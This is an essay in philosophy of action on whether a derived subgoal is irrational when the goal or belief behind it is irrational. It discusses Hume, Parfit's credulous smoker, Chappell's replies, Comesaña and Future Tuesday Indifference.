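# Do Derived Subgoals Inherit the Irrationality of the Goals and Beliefs behind Them?

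## What is a derived subgoal, and what does it mean to call one irrational?

A derived subgoal is something an agent wants or intends because she believes it will help her achieve another goal. Philosophers use the term "instrumental rationality" for taking suitable means to one's ends. If the other goal is irrational, or the belief that connects it to the subgoal is, then the subgoal may be irrational too, much as a conclusion is no better than its premises. Or the agent may have made her mistake earlier and proceeded sensibly from there. Philosophers have defended both answers, and they disagree partly because they mean different things by "irrational".

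### The parts of a derivation

Suppose a woman wants her village library to survive for its own sake. The county council meets this morning in the next city to decide whether to close it, and she wants to speak at the meeting. She wants to catch the 8.10 train because she thinks only that train would get her there in time. The library's survival is her base goal. Her belief that the council meets this morning is an ordinary factual belief. Her belief that the 8.10 would get her there in time is a means-end belief, a belief that a subgoal would help to achieve a goal or is necessary for it. The derivation is the step, or chain of steps, that takes her from the goal and the beliefs to the subgoal. Her derived subgoals include attending the meeting, catching the train, and setting the alarm for 6.30.

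Such chains can be long, but they end. Derek Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) quotes an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. A man exercises because he wants to be healthy, and he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain.

"Means" covers more than causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes actions that are part of the end (playing one measure of a sonata), meet a precondition for it (registering for a conference) or prevent an obstacle to it (getting vaccinated against an illness that would spoil the school year). A means may also offer only a chance of success. Some writers treat ends as things we desire and others as things we intend, which affects what counts as irrational. Jonathan Way points out in *Instrumental Rationality* that a person can want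 both to finish a paper tonight and to see a film on its last showing without being irrational, even though she can't do both. Intending to do both while knowing that she can't would be irrational.

Something can go wrong at every point in the woman's case. If some things are not worth wanting, her base goal could be one of them. She may be wrong about the day of the meeting, perhaps because she skimmed an email saying that the council had moved it to Thursday. She may also be wrong about the train, if the 8.10 runs only on Sundays. Even if her goal and beliefs are sound, she may make a mistake in the derivation, so that she wants to catch the 8.40 or stays in bed. Finally, the subgoal can persist after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a friend phones at half past seven to tell her that the council has cancelled the meeting. She may believe him and still feel that she must catch the train.

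### Hume's starting position

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), allowed for only some of these faults. A belief can be false because it represents things as being a certain way. He argued that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, is an "original existence" which, like thirst, represents nothing and so cannot contradict the truth. Reason can direct an existing desire towards its object by showing a person what causes what, but he thought it could neither produce a desire nor oppose one.

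Hume therefore held that a desire can be called unreasonable in only two cases. Either it rests on a false belief that something exists, or the agent, in acting on it, chooses means insufficient for the end because she has misjudged causes and effects. He then withdrew even this, writing that in such cases "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." He added the psychological claim that a derived desire vanishes once the agent sees her mistake. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it is not.

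In the example of the woman and her train, Hume's two cases correspond to a false factual belief and a false means-end belief. He left out the base goal on purpose, which is why he notoriously remarked that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. The same passage also contains versions of both answers that later writers defend. Hume says that a bad judgment makes the desire built on it unreasonable in a loose sense, but never in the strict sense.

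Hume's list also leaves out the derivation, and that looks more like an oversight. In *Reason and Desire*, Michael Smith (1988) sets out this complaint, which he associates with followers of Kant. Suppose that someone believes p, believes that if p then q, and does not believe q. Given her other beliefs, she ought to believe q, even if q is false. A rule to believe truths and avoid falsehoods cannot explain why. She needs a further rule about how to form new beliefs from old ones. Now take a man who wants to buy a Picasso, believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, and has no desire to buy it. There may be nothing wrong with his beliefs, but he has failed to move from a desire and a belief to a further desire, and on this argument that step needs its own rule.

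Smith accepts the argument. A defender of Hume could answer that a man who feels no desire for the painting does not really want a Picasso. But that answer makes the failure impossible by definition, and people do seem to neglect the obvious means to things they want.

### False beliefs and irrational beliefs

Hume wrote of false suppositions, but falsity is a poor test of irrationality. Parfit objects that if a person believes falsely, but on good grounds, that a medicine will restore her health, it is not irrational for her to want to take it. He adds that if he falsely believes his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he only thinks he has a reason to jump. Alex Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality* makes a related point about ignorance. If a plate of fish contains salmonella, a diner has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational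 for eating it if she had no way of knowing.

So the woman on her way to the council does nothing irrational if the railway company cancelled the 8.10 overnight without telling anyone, because her belief that it would run is false but well supported. If she instead ignored the timetable and chose the 8.10 because the number came to her in a dream, she would be irrational even if the train ran and got her to the meeting.

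The claim at issue is that a subgoal inherits irrationality, meaning that it is irrational because a goal or belief it rests on is irrational. Such a subgoal would not be irrational in itself. The philosopher Donald Hubin calls a desire intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality depends on nothing outside the desire, including the desirer's beliefs. The woman's desire to catch the 8.10 could hardly be irrational in that way, because the same desire would be unremarkable if she had a sound belief about trains.

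### Structural and substantive rationality

"Irrational" is also ambiguous between two standards, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip separate in their 2023 survey, *Structural Rationality*. Structural rationality is a matter of how well an agent's attitudes fit together, whatever the merits of each. If the woman intends to attend the meeting, believes she must catch the 8.10 to get there, and does not intend to catch it, her attitudes clash. (Philosophers dispute whether she must then intend to catch it or may instead give up the goal or the belief.) People can agree that she is incoherent even if they know nothing about the timetable or disagree about whether the library deserves saving. The same combination of attitudes would be a fault whatever the end and the means were.

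An attitude is substantively rational when it responds properly to the reasons or evidence the agent has. Someone who believes in astrology, or intends to gamble her life savings on a horse race, may have fully coherent attitudes. To call her irrational is to claim that she has strong reasons against the belief or the gamble, and nobody can judge that without knowing something about her situation. The diner with the infected fish is not irrational in this sense, because defenders of the notion, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip report, hold that substantive rationality depends only on reasons within the agent's reach.

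A single subgoal can meet the structural standard and fail the substantive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war, intends to do so, and knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. If he intends to press the button, that intention coheres with his other aims and beliefs. But if reasons depend on what is worth achieving, he presumably has no adequate reason to press it. On a theory that derives all reasons from the agent's own desires, however, he ought to have exactly the intentions he has. Applying the substantive standard therefore requires a view about where reasons come from.

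Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that "coherence" in this debate usually means that attitudes don't conflict, not that they positively support one another. Showing that a subgoal coheres with an agent's goals and beliefs therefore doesn't show that she has good reason to pursue it.

Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, have reserved "rationality" for the structural standard. They can say that the madman ought not to press the button and still decline to call him irrational for intending to. According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, this restriction is much less popular in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, where the orthodox view is that a person who fails to respond to her evidence is not rational. Philosophers who call a badly supported belief irrational and a subgoal built on it rational may therefore be partly switching standards between the two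 judgments.

### Three verdicts in one word

The train example shows a further ambiguity. Suppose it is Tuesday, and the woman has read in the timetable that the 8.10 runs only on Sundays. She believes it will run anyway, because her horoscope for the day was about smooth journeys, and so she wants to catch it. A neighbour who calls her irrational could mean any of three things.

He could mean that she is at fault somewhere. That is true, but it is a weak criticism because it is equally true of her while she is buttering her toast. Richard Chappell (2009) makes the same point in *Inherited Irrationality* about a man who holds an irrational belief while eating his dinner. The man's irrationality has nothing to do with the dinner.

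If he means that she reasons badly from her belief to her subgoal, he is wrong. Anyone who wanted to be at the meeting and thought the 8.10 would take them there would derive the same subgoal. She reasoned badly earlier, when she based her belief about the train on the horoscope.

Or he could mean that the want itself lacks justification. Nothing in her evidence favours being on the platform at ten past eight on a Tuesday, so one might hold that her wanting to be there is unjustified, even though she made no new mistake in coming to want it. Chappell (2009) defends this view in *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality*, where he distinguishes missteps from the states they lead to and argues that one misstep can leave several states unjustified.

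Whether a subgoal inherits irrationality depends partly on which of these verdicts we mean. An irrational goal or belief is enough to show that the agent is at fault somewhere, but not that she derived the subgoal badly, since people can reason flawlessly from terrible premises. Most of the argument is about the question that remains open, which is whether the subgoal lacks justification because its premises do.

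Epistemologists distinguish having justification for a belief from holding the belief on the basis of that justification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. A similar distinction seems possible for wants. In a variant of the story, the timetable lists the 8.10 for Tuesdays and the woman has read it, but she wants to catch the train only because of the horoscope. She has a good case for wanting to catch it, but her want does not rest on that case. A critic can fault the want as she holds it while agreeing that she should be on that train.

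### The comparison with inferred beliefs

The case for inheritance begins with beliefs. *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states the widely held principle that someone who bases one belief on another is justified in the first only if she is justified in the second. In another example from the entry, someone predicts that Fred will die shortly because a certain line on his palm is short. Even if the line is short, the palm reader isn't justified in the prediction unless he is justified in thinking that such lines have something to do with length of life. He needs support for both the evidence and its link to the conclusion. The woman's subgoal likewise rests on two beliefs, a factual one about the meeting and a means-end one about the train.

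Valid reasoning from an irrational starting point does not make the conclusion rational. Chappell gives a schematic example in which a person irrationally believes that p, irrationally believes that if p then q, and concludes that q. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is still unwarranted. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a more concrete example, adapted from Daniel Fogal, in which Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If Ali also believes that he himself cannot fly, he is inconsistent, which is a further fault. But concluding that he can fly would not give him a reasonable belief. On most views, nobody can make an unsupported belief reasonable by adopting other unsupported beliefs that entail it. Broome points out that if this were possible, every belief could make itself reasonable, because every proposition entails itself.

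The comparison is disputed. In *Justified Belief from Unjustified Belief*, Peter Murphy (2017) uses counterexamples to argue against the principle that an inferred belief is justified only if all the beliefs from which it is essentially inferred are justified, and he asks for a more permissive account. The principle is still popular, though, and even if it fails in Murphy's cases, that would not show that Ali is rational.

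Whether desires and intentions behave like inferred beliefs is much less clear. Like inferred beliefs, they have a basis. If asked why she wants to catch the 8.10, the woman will cite the meeting and the train, just as she would cite her evidence for a conclusion. In the Picasso argument, Smith also treats the step from a desire and a belief to a new desire as closely related to inference. Hume, however, pointed out that a desire represents nothing. A belief drawn from bad premises is unjustified because the believer lacks good grounds for thinking it true, but a desire cannot be true or false, so anyone who thinks that desires inherit irrationality has to name some other standard that they fail to meet. Parfit and Chappell disagree about the case of a man who wants to smoke because he irrationally believes that smoking will protect his health.

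## Does an irrational belief make the subgoal built on it irrational?

In Parfit's example, a man wants to smoke only because he wants to protect his health and believes that smoking will protect it. He gives more weight to his neighbour having smoked until the age of 100 than to all the well-known evidence that smoking kills. Everyone in the debate agrees that his belief is irrational, but they disagree about whether it makes his desire to smoke, a derived subgoal, irrational too. Parfit answers, "Not in any useful sense."

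Parfit thinks so because reasons for belief differ from reasons for desire. In his terms, a person has an apparent reason to want something if he holds beliefs whose truth would make it worth achieving, in itself or for its effects. If smoking did protect health, the smoker would have a good reason to smoke. The smoker therefore responds well to his reasons for wanting to smoke, even though he responds badly to his reasons for believing that smoking protects health. Parfit concludes that a derived desire is rational only if the agent believes that what he wants may help him achieve some aim, and that it does not matter whether that belief is rational.

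By this test, the woman who trusts her horoscope is rational in wanting to catch the 8.10. Parfit rejects most of Hume's theory of reasons, but here he comes close to Hume's strict view that the fault lies in the judgment. He says that theorists who derive all reasons from desires could easily adopt his claim.

### The comparison between two smokers

Parfit supports his verdict by comparing this credulous smoker with an informed one. The informed smoker also aims to protect his health, but he believes on excellent evidence that smoking will damage it, and he wants to smoke because of that belief. If a desire were rational whenever it rested on a rational belief, his desire would be rational, which is absurd. Parfit says that only the credulous smoker, whose belief is irrational, has a rational desire. In his view, whether a desire is rational depends on the content of the belief behind it,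 not on whether that belief is rational.

The comparison refutes only the view that a rational belief is enough to make a desire rational. Someone who thinks that desires inherit irrationality can still hold that a rational desire needs both a rational belief and a suitable derivation from it. The table sets out four cases, including one from Chappell in which a man takes the supposed healthiness of smoking as a reason to jump off a building.

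| Case | Rational belief is enough | Fit with the belief is enough (Parfit) | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient has good evidence that a medicine will cure her and wants to take it | rational | rational | rational |
| The informed smoker | rational | irrational | irrational |
| The credulous smoker | irrational | rational | irrational |
| A man thinks smoking is healthy and so wants to jump off a building | irrational | irrational | irrational |

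The informed smoker is a problem only for the view that a rational belief is enough to make a desire rational. Parfit and someone who requires both conditions agree about him and disagree only about the credulous smoker. Parfit assumes his verdict on the credulous smoker when he says that the desire to smoke is rational only if it depends on an irrational belief. Someone who requires both conditions would say that neither man's desire is rational.

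In inference, too, rational premises can lead to an irrational conclusion. Suppose a passenger knows that it is Tuesday and that the 8.10 runs only on Sundays, but concludes that the 8.10 is about to arrive. Her conclusion is irrational even though her premises are rational. This does not show that a conclusion can be rational without rational premises.

### What makes a reason apparent

Parfit also defines apparent reasons differently for beliefs and desires. A person has an apparent reason to believe something, he says, if her evidence makes it sufficiently likely to be true. But she has an apparent reason to want something if she *believes* things that would make it worth achieving. If he had defined apparent reasons for desires by the evidence too, the credulous smoker would have had no apparent reason to smoke, because nothing in the smoker's evidence makes it likely that smoking would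 do him good. Much of the difference between beliefs and desires therefore comes from the definitions, and Parfit needs to justify using different ones.

In *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be*, Kurt Sylvan quotes a similar definition from Parfit's later book, *On What Matters* (2011), and part of Parfit's motivation for it. Parfit did not want to say that a rational agent must have beliefs about reasons, because young children, dogs and cats respond to reasons without having the concept of a reason. That explains why he appeals to ordinary beliefs about the world, such as the belief that smoking protects health, but not why such a belief should count when the agent has no good evidence for it. Sylvan points out that "apparent" need not mean "believed", since things can also appear to us in perception.

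Sylvan has a further objection, which applies even when the agent's beliefs are perfectly rational. A chess beginner may know where every piece stands when the best move is to sacrifice her queen. The facts she believes give her a strong reason to make the sacrifice, and on Parfit's definition this is an apparent reason. But she can't see why the sacrifice would work, so it would be reckless of her to make it. Sylvan asks how rationality could require people to respond to considerations that they could not rationally treat as reasons. If he is right, the definition needs repair before the question of irrational beliefs arises.

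One response to the smoker's case is to require that the beliefs be rational, as Whiting does in *Keep Things in Perspective*. In his example, Holly puts on winter clothes because she believes that it is snowing. She has looked out of the window and heard the forecast, so this is sensible even if the white flakes are really blossom. If she believed it from wishful thinking, putting on the clothes would not be rational because, as Whiting puts it, "Irrationality cannot beget rationality!" But an account of rational action that mentions rational belief no longer explains rationality in other terms. Whiting accepts this but denies that the account is circular, because it explains the rationality of an act by the rationality of something else.

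But he asserts the requirement more than he argues for it. He also notes that the philosopher Mark Schroeder has denied even Parfit's claim that only rational beliefs give a person apparent reasons for further beliefs. So one could treat beliefs and desires alike by denying that either needs a rational starting point. Anyone who does this has to explain what is wrong with Ali's conclusion that he can fly, which he draws from his belief that he is Superman.

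### What the smoker ought to believe

Chappell published two replies to Parfit in June 2009, two years before *On What Matters* came out. The first uses a principle of rational transmission, on which an act is irrational for a person if she rationally ought to believe that it is irrational for her. Given his evidence, the smoker ought to believe that he has no reason to smoke. Chappell says the smoker therefore ought to believe that smoking is irrational for him, and it follows from the principle that smoking is irrational for him.

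Parfit's defender might accept only a weaker principle, that an act is irrational if the agent actually has the belief she ought to have. The smoker thinks he ought to smoke, so he lacks that belief and the principle doesn't apply to him. One could then say that he might as well smoke. Chappell replies that smoking would be consistent with the man's irrational beliefs, but that this doesn't make it sensible.

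Parfit could resist earlier in the argument. Even if the smoker ought to believe that he has no reason to smoke, it follows that he ought to believe smoking is irrational for him only if the rationality of an act depends on the agent's evidence. On Parfit's view, it depends on what the agent in fact believes. A smoker who accepted Parfit's theory could therefore conclude that smoking was pointless and yet rational for anyone with his beliefs, though by then he would hardly still believe that smoking was good for him. The transmission principle may be true, but it won't convince anyone who doesn't already accept that rationality depends on evidence.

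The lucky smoker case gives a better argument. Parfit had suggested we say only that the smoker has no reason to smoke, because his belief is false. Chappell asks us to suppose that all the medical evidence is misleading and smoking protects health. The man's belief is now true, though his only evidence for it is still his neighbour, and he has an excellent reason to smoke. His decision looks just as foolish as before. If we still criticise it, our original criticism can't have been that he had no reason to smoke.

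Parfit could still say that in both versions we are criticising the belief. He says that the man is irrational when he wants to smoke, but that the irrationality is in his belief and not in his desire. Chappell thinks this separates the two too sharply, because the man wants to smoke on the basis of the belief, whereas he would want his dinner with or without it. That seems right, but Chappell still has to show that a fault in the belief is also a fault in the desire based on it.

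### Why beliefs would inherit irrationality and desires would not

Parfit thinks that beliefs do inherit irrationality, which is the most puzzling part of his position. If the smoker concluded that doctors should prescribe cigarettes, Parfit would call that further belief irrational too. Chappell's second reply, *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality*, quotes his explanation from *On What Matters*. Parfit says it would be misleading to call the act of smoking practically irrational, because the man's only mistake is failing to respond to his reasons for belief. It would also be misleading to call it epistemically irrational, as a badly supported belief is, because he does not fail to respond to those reasons *in smoking*. A further belief is at least the kind of thing that can be epistemically irrational.

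Parfit then proposes that we call desires and acts irrational only when the agent fails to respond to "clear and strongly decisive" practical reasons against them. In his second reply, Chappell argues that the smoker is irrational by this standard. The harm that smoking does is a decisive practical reason against it, and the reason is clear, at least in the sense that the smoker's evidence makes it obvious. The smoker escapes the charge only if "clear" means "believed", but then Parfit has assumed without argument that beliefs matter and evidence doesn't.

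Chappell argues that responding to practical reasons involves noticing the relevant facts and then seeing what they count in favour of. The smoker fails to notice the facts. Someone who knew that smoking was deadly and took this as a reason to smoke would misjudge what the facts counted in favour of, and Chappell calls that failure perversity, as opposed to mere stupidity. He suspects that Parfit uses "practically irrational" to mean "perverse". In that sense the smoker is clearly not practically irrational, since he cares about the right things.

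But that shows only what kind of mistake the smoker made, not which of his states it leaves unjustified. Chappell grants that the smoker made only one mistake, an epistemic one, but claims that it leaves the belief, the desire and the act all unjustified. He does not claim that the inherited fault makes the smoker more irrational overall. Parfit cannot reply that the smoker makes no new mistake in forming his desire, because Parfit himself says that a belief validly inferred from an irrational one inherits its irrationality, even though the inference involves no new mistake either.

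Parfit says that he uses "irrational" in its ordinary sense, for what deserves the sort of strong criticism that we also express with "foolish", "stupid" and "crazy", so he and Chappell are not simply using the word differently. Taking up an unpleasant and deadly habit for the sake of one's health, on the evidence of one old neighbour, seems to deserve all three words. If Parfit had stipulated that "irrational" meant "perverse", he and Chappell would have little left to disagree about.

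### The exception for beliefs about reasons

Parfit confines his claim to non-normative beliefs, such as the belief that smoking protects health. He thinks a desire based on a normative belief, which is a belief about what is worth wanting or what there is reason to do, is rational only if the belief is rational. This applies to a man who wants agony because he believes it is worth having for its own sake, or who prefers it on a Tuesday because he believes that future Tuesdays don't matter.

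Parfit explains the difference with a man in a burning building who knows that jumping is the only way to save his life. This fact gives the man a reason to jump. He also has a reason to *believe* that he has a reason to jump, which is the obvious truth that, since jumping would save his life, he has a reason to do it. Parfit insists that the practical and epistemic reasons are distinct, though they partly overlap. In the smoker's case they are very different, because one concerns evidence about the effects of smoking and the other concerns the value of health. So the smoker can fail to respond to the evidence without failing to respond to the value.

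The exception is hard to keep narrow. Imagine two men with the credulous smoker's evidence. The first believes that smoking protects health and so wants a cigarette. The second has the same belief, but also thinks "so I have a good reason to smoke", and wants a cigarette because of that thought. The thought is about reasons, and on his evidence it is irrational. Read literally, the exception makes only the second man's desire irrational. This is hard to believe, since he has only spelled out what the first man took for granted.

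Parfit's defender could limit the exception to mistakes about what *counts* as a reason. The reflective smoker makes no such mistake, because protecting one's health really would be a reason to smoke. This restriction is sensible, but it amounts to saying that only perversity is practically irrational, which Chappell contests. Chappell also doubts the exception as it stands. Parfit writes in *On What Matters* that irrational beliefs about reasons make a person "in one way practically irrational". Chappell answers in *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* that someone might believe he ought to do evil but never act on it, and so could behave entirely sensibly despite his crazy opinions.

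### Comesaña's argument from action

In *A Plea for Falsehoods*, Juan Comesaña defends the inheritance view for actions as part of an argument that false beliefs can be rational. He is responding to philosophers who say that a false belief is at best excusable. He imagines someone who goes to the cinema to meet a friend because she believes that he will be there, but the friend unpredictably goes to the park. Comesaña argues that her trip is still rational, and that it would not be if her belief were irrational. He concludes that her belief can be both false and rational.

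Parfit denies that the trip is rational only if the belief behind it is rational. As Comesaña points out, Parfit would then have to call the trip rational even if the woman making it believed that her friend was at the cinema because of a Ouija board. Comesaña's cinema argument assumes that a rational trip requires a rational belief, so he has to support that premise separately.

Epistemologists normally assume that a belief can make another belief rational only if it is rational itself, and Comesaña puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks action is different. He agrees with Parfit that it makes little sense to call an action epistemically irrational, but he sees no need to. Consider a woman who wants water, rationally believes that the glass in front of her contains gin, and drinks it. Her action is practically irrational because it doesn't match her belief. Comesaña says that an action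 that matches an irrational belief is practically irrational in the same sense. We don't need two senses of "irrational" for beliefs, although a person can go wrong either by relying on a bad premise or by drawing a conclusion that her premise doesn't support. This resolves Parfit's worry about which label to use, but it leaves open whether the credulous smoker's desire is irrational at all.

One might object that people act on credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and that all-or-nothing beliefs drop out once we describe the choice properly. Comesaña answers that beliefs still determine which possibilities an agent considers at all. In a fuller version of the story, the friend has said that he will go to the cinema if it rains and to the park if it doesn't, and the forecast gives a 0.9 probability of rain. She values meeting him in either place at 9, being alone in the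 park at 8, and being alone at the cinema at 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

- cinema: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2
- park: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1

The calculation favours the cinema, but only because she takes her friend at his word. With these values, the cinema is the better choice only if the probability of finding him there is above 8/9, or about 0.889. If she allowed even a 2 per cent chance that he would do the opposite of what he said, that probability would fall to 0.884 and she should go to the park. Her choice therefore depends on her belief that he means what he says, although that belief appears nowhere in the calculation. Comesaña says that if she had ample evidence that he was lying, she would be solving the wrong decision problem.

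Comesaña reports a different difficulty raised by an anonymous referee. Someone may believe something irrationally and also have exactly the right credence in it, so that both support the same action. The referee considered the action rational. Comesaña disagrees, but notes that he could restrict his premise to actions that the irrational belief supports and the rational credence does not. The restricted premise would still cover the credulous smoker, because no credence his evidence supports would make it sensible to smoke for his health.

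### If acting on the belief is irrational, what should the agent do?

Comesaña also constructs an argument for Parfit's side that Parfit did not give. Suppose you want to meet your friend and irrationally believe that he is at the cinema. If it isn't rational to go there, what is it rational to do? Staying away seems no better, given what you want and believe.

Comesaña answers by distinguishing ex-ante from ex-post rationality. An option is rational ex ante if it is the best one given the beliefs and credences that your evidence supports, whether or not you hold them. Your action is rational ex post only if the attitudes you act on are rational and you hold them for good reasons. Suppose your friend told you he would be at the cinema, but you believe it only because you trust the Ouija board. Going there is rational ex ante, but if you go because of that belief, your action is not rational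 ex post. For the credulous smoker, not smoking is presumably the rational option ex ante, since on his evidence smoking has a much worse expected effect on his health.

So as long as your belief is irrational, nothing you do based on it is rational ex post. Comesaña admits that this is a kind of dilemma, but he argues that it is tolerable because some option is still rational ex ante. You also brought the dilemma on yourself, like someone who has made two incompatible promises, and you can escape it by forming your beliefs properly.

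This is a fair reply, but it gives little help to someone who still holds the irrational belief. If the credulous smoker refuses a cigarette while still believing that it would protect his health, he does what his evidence supports but acts against his own aims as he sees them. Parfit's verdict at least reflects the fact that smoking, unlike refusing, fits the man's attitudes. Comesaña takes up the problem in his later book, *Being Rational and Being Right* (2020). Fernández-Vargas (2024), in *Comesaña's Experientialism*, reports that one chapter deals with whether attitudes formed on irrational starting beliefs ought still to cohere with those beliefs. Comesaña connects this with the problem of what a person ought to do once she has failed to do what she ought.

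### Criticism of Comesaña's book

In the book, Comesaña calls the claim that rational action requires rational belief "Fumerton's principle". He combines it with experientialism, the theory that a person's evidence consists of the propositions her experience justifies her in believing without inference. Some of these propositions may be false. Suppose a friend hands you a marble that looks just like a sweet. Your experience justifies you in believing that it is a sweet, so you may ignore the possibility that it is a marble when you decide whether to put it in your mouth.

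Marushak (2023), in a review that shares the book's title, *Being Rational and Being Right*, thinks that this leaves people with too little evidence to rule out the possibilities they ignore when they act. You also ignore the possibility that the sweet contains razor blades, or that you will have a fatal allergic reaction to it, and it is doubtful that your experience rules those out. Comesaña can't say that you rule them out by inference from what you see, because he denies that such inferences yield evidence. He could allow people to ignore possibilities that their evidence leaves open, but Marushak warns that he would then risk losing the plausible constraint that rational action requires rational belief.

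Mark Schroeder is the critic who comes closest to the present question. You are justified in believing that you won't die this morning, and you can ignore the possibility when you decide whether to carry an umbrella. But if you also ignore it when deciding whether to start paying for life insurance before lunch, you will put off the payment. You can reason the same way every half-day and never buy insurance. In *Experientialism Unidealized*, Schroeder (2021) concludes that no single set of possibilities is safe to ignore in every decision. He thinks that believing something means relying on it by default, and that a sensible default may be wrong to follow on a particular occasion. People also rely on things they don't believe, as engineers do when they assume classical mechanics to build a bridge.

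In the insurance case, the subgoal of putting off the payment rests on a rational belief and suits that belief, but the subgoal still seems irrational. So even if a rational subgoal requires both a rational belief and a suitable derivation, the two together may not be enough.

Fernández-Vargas raises a more technical doubt about whether experience can justify a belief without support from evidence the person already has. Comesaña says that to be justified in believing that an animal at the zoo is a zebra, you need justification for believing that it isn't a painted mule, and looking at it may not give you that. These objections all concern what makes a belief rational and when an agent may rely on it. None of them is a defence of Parfit, because someone could accept them all and still think that the credulous smoker should not want to smoke.

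### Wanting to think of a number in order not to think of one

The whole debate treats the belief as one thing and the desire as another. Lorin Thompson, an undergraduate at the University of York, found a case in which they are harder to pull apart, and Chappell published it in *Student Spotlight* (2016). Chappell had assumed that a derived desire could be irrational only because of something outside it. One could always imagine circumstances in which the means-end belief was true, as it would be if smoking did protect health, and in which the desire was therefore a reasonable one. Thompson's example is the desire to think of a number in order not to think of a number at the same time. No circumstances would make that reasonable. (Counting to ten in order to stop thinking about numbers afterwards might just work, so the timing matters.)

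A reader named Alex replied that the description is ambiguous. The person may want something impossible, to think of a number and thereby not think of one. That desire may be no more irrational than wishing that pi were even. Or he may want to think of a number because he hopes to avoid thinking of one and believes that this is the way to do it. Then nothing is wrong with the desire itself, and the fault lies in the belief. Hubin's test supports the second half of this reply. Under that test, an intrinsically irrational desire must be irrational whatever else the person believes, and wanting to think of a number is ordinary in someone filling in a lottery ticket.

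Chappell answered that he thinks of a derived desire as a complex state, made up of a desire for the end and a means-end belief joined in the right way. If so, the belief is part of the desire, which would make Thompson's case different from the smoker's. The smoker's belief is irrational only because of the evidence he happens to have, so even on this picture the irrationality depends on something outside his desire. In Thompson's case, the belief that one can avoid thinking of a number by thinking of one is incoherent whatever the evidence. But Chappell conceded that a follower of Hume could accept all this and still say that only the belief component is at fault.

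Parfit's view has the awkward result that the person's desire is rational even though satisfying it is certain to defeat its purpose. The person believes that what he wants will help him achieve an aim, and on this view it doesn't matter whether that belief is rational. Parfit could ask instead whether the truth of the belief would give him a reason to think of a number. But the belief could not be true, and if it were, it is unclear what would be a reason for what.

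## Does an irrational goal pass its irrationality to the means?

The credulous smoker wants to be healthy, which is a good goal, and his irrationality comes entirely from his beliefs. Other agents have sound beliefs but a goal that looks crazy. Before asking whether such a goal makes the means to it irrational, we need to know whether a base goal can be irrational at all. Philosophers' answers depend on where they think reasons come from.

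### Where reasons for goals come from

On a desire-based theory, all practical reasons come from the agent's desires or aims. In the simpler of two versions Parfit describes, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it might help fulfil one of her present desires. In the other, she has a reason to do it if and only if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating about them. On a value-based theory, her reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. The two theories usually support the same acts, because most of what people want is in some way worth having.

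Value-based and desire-based theories disagree about whether we can have reasons for our base goals. Suppose someone wants to avoid pain for its own sake, and we ask what reason she has to want this. A value-based theorist can point to what pain is like, but a desire-based theorist has to find a desire that supplies the reason. It can't be the desire to avoid pain, because having a desire is not a reason to have it. Some other desire might give her a reason to want to avoid pain for the sake of something else, but not for its own sake. Parfit concludes that, on desire-based theories, nobody has reasons to want anything for its own sake, and so no base goal can be contrary to reason.

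He thinks this is fatal to such theories, because every chain of means and ends would then depend on a desire that the agent has no reason to have. He therefore calls the theories "built on sand". A follower of Hume can agree that the chains depend on such desires but deny that this is a defect.

Parfit thinks some base desires aren't open to criticism. If some people like a sensation that others hate, neither group is mistaken. Thirst, similarly, is neither rational nor irrational. He does criticise some of our desires *about* such states, like preferences between future pains, but he calls only the clearest and worst cases "irrational".

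### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

Parfit's example of an irrational base goal is an imaginary man with what he calls Future Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his future suffering in the ordinary way, unless it will come on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs. He knows the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a conventional division of the calendar. Parfit says the man's preference is irrational because the greater pain is a strong reason against it and the day of the week is no reason for it.

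The man makes no factual mistake, which matters because Parfit means the example to isolate a fault in what the man wants. If the man thought that pain on Tuesdays was unreal, Parfit would call his preference rational, however silly the belief, just as he calls the smoker's desire rational.

Nobody has this attitude, but Parfit compares it with a familiar one. Someone might prefer an hour of agony tomorrow to an hour of mild pain now. Parfit thinks this is irrational too, because one day's delay could not make up for the difference between mild pain and agony. He thinks it is less irrational, though, because distance in time might give us *some* reason to care less about a pain.

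A desire-based theorist might object that on Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop. Parfit replies that desire-based theories count only present desires, either those a person has or those he would have now if he had deliberated on the facts. Anyone who says that the man should already care about what he will want on Tuesday is making the value-based claim that some things are worth caring about whether or not one does.

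### Replies on the man's behalf

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, asks almost exactly this question. He calls a base desire "rationally impotent" if its irrationality prevents it from making the acts that satisfy it rational. He argues that nobody has shown that any base desire that is logically possible to satisfy is impotent.

Hubin rejects Hume's argument that desires can't be contrary to reason because they represent nothing. Actions represent nothing either, and they can be irrational. For example, a gambler may know that the events he is betting on are independent and want only to maximise his winnings, and still bet as though one event affected the next. His betting is irrational even though his beliefs are not. Hubin still accepts Hume's conclusion, because he thinks the attempts to refute it fail.

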